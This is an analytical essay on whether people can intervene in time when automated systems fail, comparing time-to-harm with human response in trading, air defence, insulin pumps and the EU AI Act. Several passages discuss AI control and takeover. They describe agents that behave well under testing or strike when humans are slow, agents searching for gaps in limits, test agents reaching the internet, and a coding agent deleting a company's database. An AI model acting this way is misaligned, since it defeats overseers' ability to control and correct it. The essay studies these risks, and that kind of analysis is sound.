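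Even if the magnet effect is real, a breaker may be worth having. According to an earlier abstract of Chen's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), whether a breaker leaves investors as a whole better or worse off depends on how much they trade to share risk and how much they speculate irrationally. The case for halting a single share seems stronger for faulty programs. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found in a simulation that breakers were preferable to price limits only when mistaken orders caused the fall and the rule applied to individual shares.

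Chen recommends setting the trigger well outside a market's normal movements and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. He saw no obvious signs of disorder as the US market approached its triggers in March 2020. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* concludes from theory that a halt triggered by volatility rather than price level would weaken the magnet effect. But a volatile market may still be working properly.

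A fixed trigger can halt trading often in a turbulent year. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that a circuit breaker halted trading on 28 July after South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, had been down more than 8% for over a minute. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports another halt the next day, which it describes as the eighth. By comparison, the US market-wide breaker stopped trading on only five days between 1988 and 2020. An 8% trigger may therefore be too tight for the Korean market in such a year, but the number of halts doesn't show whether the breaker itself caused any of them.

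## Where human oversight can work

A person with five minutes to stop a failing system can do something useful, but usually not what they would do with five hours. Comparing time-to-harm (T_h) with the stages of a human response gives four cases. This division is ad hoc, and its boundaries differ from job to job.

### Four cases

| Time-to-harm | What people can do once the failure starts | What they need beforehand | Example |
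|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter than human reaction | Nothing until afterwards, when they can review it | Hard limits and automatic protection | A car that accelerates by itself and does harm in half a second |
| Long enough to react but not to diagnose | Stop the system on a simple signal | A clear alarm, a working stop control and a safe state to stop in | A crane driver who gets an alarm |
| Long enough to diagnose | Choose among several remedies | Good displays, training and alternatives | The Milford Haven refinery, where the crew had about five hours |
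| Longer than institutional deliberation | Managers, auditors and regulators can change the system or its rules | Checks that reveal the harm early enough | A mistaken order that a factory won't start on for weeks |

Stopping a system on a simple signal takes t_detect + t_act + t_effect, because a rule agreed in advance leaves almost nothing to diagnose or decide. Suppose that stopping it takes 30 seconds, diagnosis takes another 20 minutes, and managers need two days to meet and decide (invented figures). If T_h is ten seconds, only limits set beforehand can help. If it is five minutes, people can stop the system. An hour also gives them time to find the cause, and a week gives managers time to discuss it. But if a slow monitor adds ten minutes to detection, people can no longer stop the system within five minutes, although the system hasn't changed.

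The tolerable loss matters just as much. Knight Capital lost an average of about $170,000 a second, or $50 million in about five minutes. Only a machine could have stopped the loss at $170,000, but a person with permission to disconnect the router could have stopped it at $50 million. Knight's staff began by looking for the cause instead, and the firm lost $460 million in 45 minutes. Beginning that way would have been right only if the firm could tolerate losing more than that.

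They couldn't have known at 9:31 that morning how large the loss would be. But people who don't know how much time they have should generally assume they have little and stop the system first, if stopping is safe.

A slow failure can also turn into a fast one. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, grid operators had about two hours in which they could have started more hydroelectric stations. After the first large disconnection, they had 22 seconds. Extra human attention would have helped most during those two hours.

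Even a very long T_h doesn't guarantee that an institution will act in time. The US aviation regulator had 132 days between the two 737 MAX crashes and was still reviewing a draft when the second crash happened. The system may also change while people deliberate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines control lag as a situation in which the time between significant changes to a system is shorter than the time people need to assess a change and respond to it. If a developer updates a system every month and a review takes three months, each verdict concerns a version three updates old. The paper adds that control lag may do no harm if existing restrictions already cover the change or the developer waits for the review.

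### What people need besides time

Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that a reviewer needs usable evidence, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome, as well as time. Without these, approval becomes a formality. Each was missing in an earlier case. The drivers on Volvo's test track saw the obstacle but didn't understand that they had to act. Zillow's employees allegedly warned that the company was overpaying, but they couldn't lower the offers themselves. The Meta director understood what her agent was doing and had the authority to stop it, but the stop command on her phone didn't work.

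Suppose each of the four conditions holds 90% of the time, independently of the others. People would then respond successfully to 0.9⁴, or 66%, of failures. Unlimited time would raise this to only 73%, because the other three conditions would each still fail 10% of the time.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates *oversight capability*, which includes a person's authority, skills and willingness to act, from *intervention feasibility*, which is whether an available action would address the risk in the current situation. Under this framework, people must also have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Gaube and colleagues point out that the time between a warning sign and the failure limits how far people can intervene.

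They tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down everyone's role showed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight. Each might leave it to the other, and having more time wouldn't fix that.

The framework helps designers ask whether intervention is feasible, but it doesn't show them how to calculate the answer. Its template has entries for how often people monitor and intervene, but none for how quickly harm develops. Adding an estimated T_h and a tested response latency for each type of failure would make it much easier to determine whether people can intervene in time. Gaube and colleagues accept that people may be unable to oversee some systems in real time, especially groups of interacting agents. For those systems, they suggest that designers build in guardrails before deployment.

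They also warn about making someone responsible for harm without giving them the power to prevent it. That person can't make the system safer but can take the blame, which may reduce the pressure on the designers to fix the system.

### Automating urgent decisions

If people can't decide in time, the simplest answer is to let a machine decide. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens set out an influential version of this idea in a 2000 paper, "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation". They divided a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each part to a different degree, so a machine might do all the analysis and leave the choice to a person.

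The paper uses a ten-level scale to rank how far a choice is automated. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. A system designed for level 6 works in practice at level 7 if the operator needs longer than the veto period, such as twelve seconds when the computer allows five.

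Parasuraman and his colleagues were wary of automating risky decisions, because people who don't make the decisions lose their skill and their awareness of the situation. But they made an exception for emergencies in which a person has no time to respond, such as a reactor fault that triggers the automatic insertion of control rods.

The Japanese engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki analysed a harder example, an engine failure during take-off. Before each flight, pilots calculate a decision speed, V1. Up to V1 they can stop on the runway, and above it they should take off even if an engine has failed. Suppose an aircraft reaches V1 at 72 metres a second, is accelerating at 2 m/s², and can brake at 3 m/s² (invented figures). If the pilot starts braking one second late, the aircraft needs about 120 metres more runway.

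Inagaki concluded from probability models that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final say. If the engine fails well before V1, the pilot has time to judge whether to abort the takeoff. If it fails just before V1, the pilot may not decide in time, so the computer should have the final say. This argument is stronger than a general claim that machines are faster, because it assigns authority according to the time remaining.

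Whether automation is the better choice depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a machine always acts in time but decides wrongly in 1% of cases, while a person with enough time decides wrongly in 0.1%. If a late response does as much harm as a wrong decision, the machine is better whenever the person would be late more than about 0.9% of the time. With the log standard deviations used earlier for the two durations (0.5 and 0.7), people are late that often when the median T_h is less than about 7.6 times the median response time. So a machine that makes ten times as many wrong decisions may still be the better choice even when people typically have several times as long as they need.

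The machine's 1% is the weak point of this calculation. It has to include unusual cases, such as a bad sensor or an emergency that the designers didn't consider. MCAS reacted promptly to a false sensor reading on both 737 MAX flights.

### The human veto in air defence

Air-defence crews often supervise systems that can detect, classify and engage a target faster than people can. The best argument for giving the crew a veto is that they may have information the system lacks, such as that friendly aircraft are due to pass. Many people also think a human should be responsible for a decision to kill, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

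American Patriot batteries severely tested this arrangement during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, one shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery got no reply when it queried the aircraft's identification equipment. The Patriot crew believed they were the target and had no wider picture of the airspace to check this against, so they fired. They could have chosen not to, but almost all their information about the aircraft came from the system they were supposed to check.

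Mistaking the aircraft for a missile probably also made the crew think they had less time. To use invented figures, a missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers 60 kilometres in one minute, while a jet flying at 250 metres a second takes four minutes. If the crew had known it was an aircraft, they would have had longer to find out whose it was.

In the Navy case, according to Scharre's later book *Army of None*, the battery was tracking a missile that didn't exist. The battery was in an automatic firing mode, and it fired when the crew followed an order to make the launchers ready. The crew didn't realise that their last real chance to use their veto was before they obeyed that order.

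The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified even one sortie in 5,000 as a missile, it would have produced about eight false targets, and a crew that approved every target would have been wrong nearly half the time.

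The panel noted that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust it. It recommended involving them more, with changes to the software, displays and training. This seems right when the sky is full of friendly aircraft, but it might lead to more deaths in a heavy missile attack, which the automatic mode is meant to handle. A veto protects people much better where waiting does little harm. Knight's staff could have stopped to diagnose the problem, but holding fire to do the same is dangerous if the missile is real.

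People who review AI agents' work also have too many decisions to make in too little time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that the volume and speed of AI-generated work force human reviewers either to approve it as a formality or to hand the review to more agents. In both cases, a person may formally keep the veto but exercise little judgement.

### Moving oversight to design and audit

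People can also act before and after the fast stage. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control, which operates beforehand or in real time to prevent failures, from oversight, which consists of governance and later review. In its terms, a hard limit counts as control and an audit as oversight.

Herrmann, by contrast, thinks the power to review can't be separated from the power to intervene. That is convincing for a person supervising a parking car, who has to see what it is doing to stop it. But when harm takes milliseconds, people have to separate the two by setting limits beforehand and reviewing the results later.

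The strongest argument for this approach is that people judge better when they aren't in a hurry. Grid engineers, for example, decide in advance which customers should lose power first.

An audit after a failure can only prevent later failures. If a system has ten hidden faults, automatic protection limits each to a loss of $50,000, and an audit finds and fixes each fault after it first appears, the total loss can't exceed $500,000. This is a reasonable way to learn if the owner can afford that loss. But if one of the faults could ruin the company or kill someone, an audit afterwards would be too late to prevent that harm.

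### Keeping autonomous systems out

Some people would keep autonomous systems out of any setting where they could do damage that would be intolerable even once. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the imminent danger from an AI system depends less on its intelligence than on how much control it has over critical infrastructure. If so, restricting that control is the most important safeguard.

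The paper concedes that its approach can't stop an agent that gets around the restrictions before anyone takes countermeasures and then acts as soon as it has control. Enforcing a ban also takes time if someone must first notice the violation. A physical barrier, such as keeping a pump's controls off any network, doesn't depend on anyone noticing in time.

Fast and dangerous settings often depend on automation, so banning it from them completely would be a mistake. Relays, for example, disconnect overloaded power lines without human approval, and a grid without them would be much more dangerous. A relay can do only one thing, so engineers can work out in advance what happens if it does so at the wrong time. A more defensible rule would ban only systems whose possible actions nobody can set limits on.

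People who want to keep automation out also can't always control how fast they have to respond. An air-defence crew can't choose the speed of an attacker's missiles, but a bank can usually stop an AI agent from making large payments by itself, and will lose little more than convenience.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

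- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, the two articles cover understanding, authority and a workable action fairly well.

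Neither of them sets a response time. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A regulator could reasonably argue that people can't oversee a system "effectively" if they always respond too late, but the article gives no number or test for this. A provider might fit a stop button that takes two seconds to work on a system that does its damage in one second. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article normally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The lack of a time limit matters less there because action has to wait for people.

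The high-risk rules were mostly due to apply from August 2026. According to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU has delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and the operation of power supplies. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts, it has delayed them to 2 August 2028.

Many fast or autonomous systems will remain outside Article 14 even then. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so Patriot would be exempt. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists recruitment agents as high-risk and programming agents under transparency and cybersecurity rules. Article 14 would therefore probably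 not have applied to the programming agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems designed to run largely without people. Technical standards may fill part of this gap. The standard on human oversight was still a working draft in early 2026, and Nannini and colleagues argue that any such standard will have to address agents that carry out many steps on their own. It could sensibly include a timing requirement too. The standard for safety systems in chemical plants already requires engineers to compare the speed of their equipment with the time until a hazardous event. An equivalent for AI could require providers to state T_h for each foreseeable failure and to show, in tests with ordinary users, that people can respond within that time.

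### Which systems may run unattended

The margin can also help decide whether a narrow AI system, built for one task, may run with nobody watching. If people check it at intervals of I and need a further time R to stop it, the most it can lose is:

worst loss = min(C, r·(I + R))

Here r is the highest rate of loss that the system's limits allow, and C is a cap on the total loss. The system may run unattended if the worst loss does not exceed the tolerable loss.

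The refund program from the previous section could issue six $50 refunds a minute, so it would lose at most $9,000 if people stopped it within 30 minutes. If nobody looks at it for 16 hours overnight and stopping it then takes another 30 minutes, it could lose $297,000. The owner can either pay someone to watch it overnight or cap the night's refunds at $9,000.

Human oversight is harder when people can't undo what the machine has already done. An automated insulin pump adjusts doses using readings from a glucose sensor, often while the user is asleep, and the user can't remove insulin already delivered. Suppose, using invented figures, that a faulty dose would bring the user's blood sugar dangerously low in 90 minutes, an alarm sounds after 60, and eating sugar takes 15 minutes to work. A user who takes 10 minutes to wake up and eat has 5 minutes to spare, but one who takes 20 minutes is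 5 minutes too late. If a limit on the dose made blood sugar fall half as fast, the alarm would sound after 120 minutes and the danger would come after 180, giving the slower user 25 minutes to spare.

Under this test, a narrow system isn't necessarily safer than a general one. Knight's router had a single job and still failed badly, while a general-purpose agent may be safe in an isolated copy of a database. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) is most concerned about AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants strict liability for its developers, with exemptions to encourage more limited systems. His three properties describe the system itself, but the margin also depends on the system's permissions and on who is available to stop it.

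The test is easier to apply to a narrow system. An insulin pump can give too much insulin or too little, so an engineer can calculate the worst dose. An agent that can run any command has too many possible actions for anyone to list, and the worst loss it can cause depends on what its permissions rule out. If nobody can state a credible upper limit on that loss, the agent hasn't passed the test.

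A regulator would also have to consider all the copies of a program together. If a thousand people each own a copy that could lose $9,000 overnight, each owner may find that risk acceptable. But if a shared fault makes every copy fail on the same night, the total loss is $9 million, and a single insurer or payment company might have to bear it.

The test works best for accidental faults. An agent that behaves well during tests, or chooses a moment when people are slow to respond, could make both durations in the test misleading.

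### Aguirre's argument from speed

Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, thinks people couldn't control superintelligence. By this he means AI that far surpasses people at mental work. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he defines meaningful control as being able to understand a system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that the differences between people and superintelligence in speed, complexity and depth of thought would make such control impossible or meaningless.

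He illustrates this with a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of her company's speed. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or more than two weeks. A half-hour meeting with her takes more than a day of company time. Her employees mean well, but they can't wait for her, so they find ways to make decisions without her. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, calls the analogy quite persuasive in his newsletter, *Import AI 435*.

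AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x risk from loss of control through speed* claims more generally that people need time to make choices that are better than random, so if events move fast enough, people no longer have a meaningful influence on the outcome. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the milder claim that human operators' thinking speed, attention and reliability naturally limit which systems people could control, even in principle.

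People already control machines that act much faster than they do, so a difference in speed doesn't by itself rule out control. Trading programs and grid relays act in a fraction of a second, and nobody approves each trade or disconnection. People set the limits beforehand and can change them later. Aguirre's chief executive could likewise forbid her company to spend more than a set amount while she sleeps.

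But such limits depend on someone knowing how the system can fail. Spain's automatic load shedding worked as designed in 2025, but it responded to low frequency, and the blackout began with high voltage. Grid engineers had decades of experience with a system that wasn't trying to get round their protections, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence.

An AI system that looks for gaps is also much more likely to find them. Suppose a set of limits blocks 9,999 of 10,000 routes to some harm. A fault that takes one route at random has a 0.01% chance of getting through. An agent that tries 1,000 different routes a day will get through in about five days on average. OpenAI's agents reached the internet the day after the company resumed its tests, even though staff had just fixed the weaknesses they had found.

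The rejoinder is therefore strong against anyone who expects existing limits to hold without much further work, but it doesn't prove that no limits could hold. Aguirre accepts that a route to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory, through mathematically verified systems whose capabilities developers expand gradually. He thinks this would require developers to reverse almost all their current priorities.

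Mandatory waiting periods may work especially well on fast systems. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* points out that they hold back a superintelligent agent disproportionately, because it has less other work to do while it waits. Suppose a project takes people 90 days of thinking and 10 days of physical experiments. A machine that thinks 50 times faster would finish it in about 12 days. A 30-day wait for authorisation would make the human project 30% longer, but the machine's project would take about three and a half times as long.

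A delay helps only if the machine can't skip it, and many harmful actions on a computer require neither experiments nor anyone's permission. The machine's owners may also remove the delay because it costs them money. Aguirre expects competition to push companies to do this, and experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than new users do. A waiting period is more likely to last if a regulator or a separate company enforces it.

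In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre also proposes hard caps on the computing power that AI systems may use, partly to stop them from operating too quickly. Such a cap would slow an agent's thinking, but not necessarily the other machines that carry out its commands. PocketOS's agent took nine seconds to delete the company's database. Slowing every step 50-fold would have given people seven and a half minutes to stop it, but a cap on the agent wouldn't have slowed the deletion itself, which the hosting service's computers carried out.
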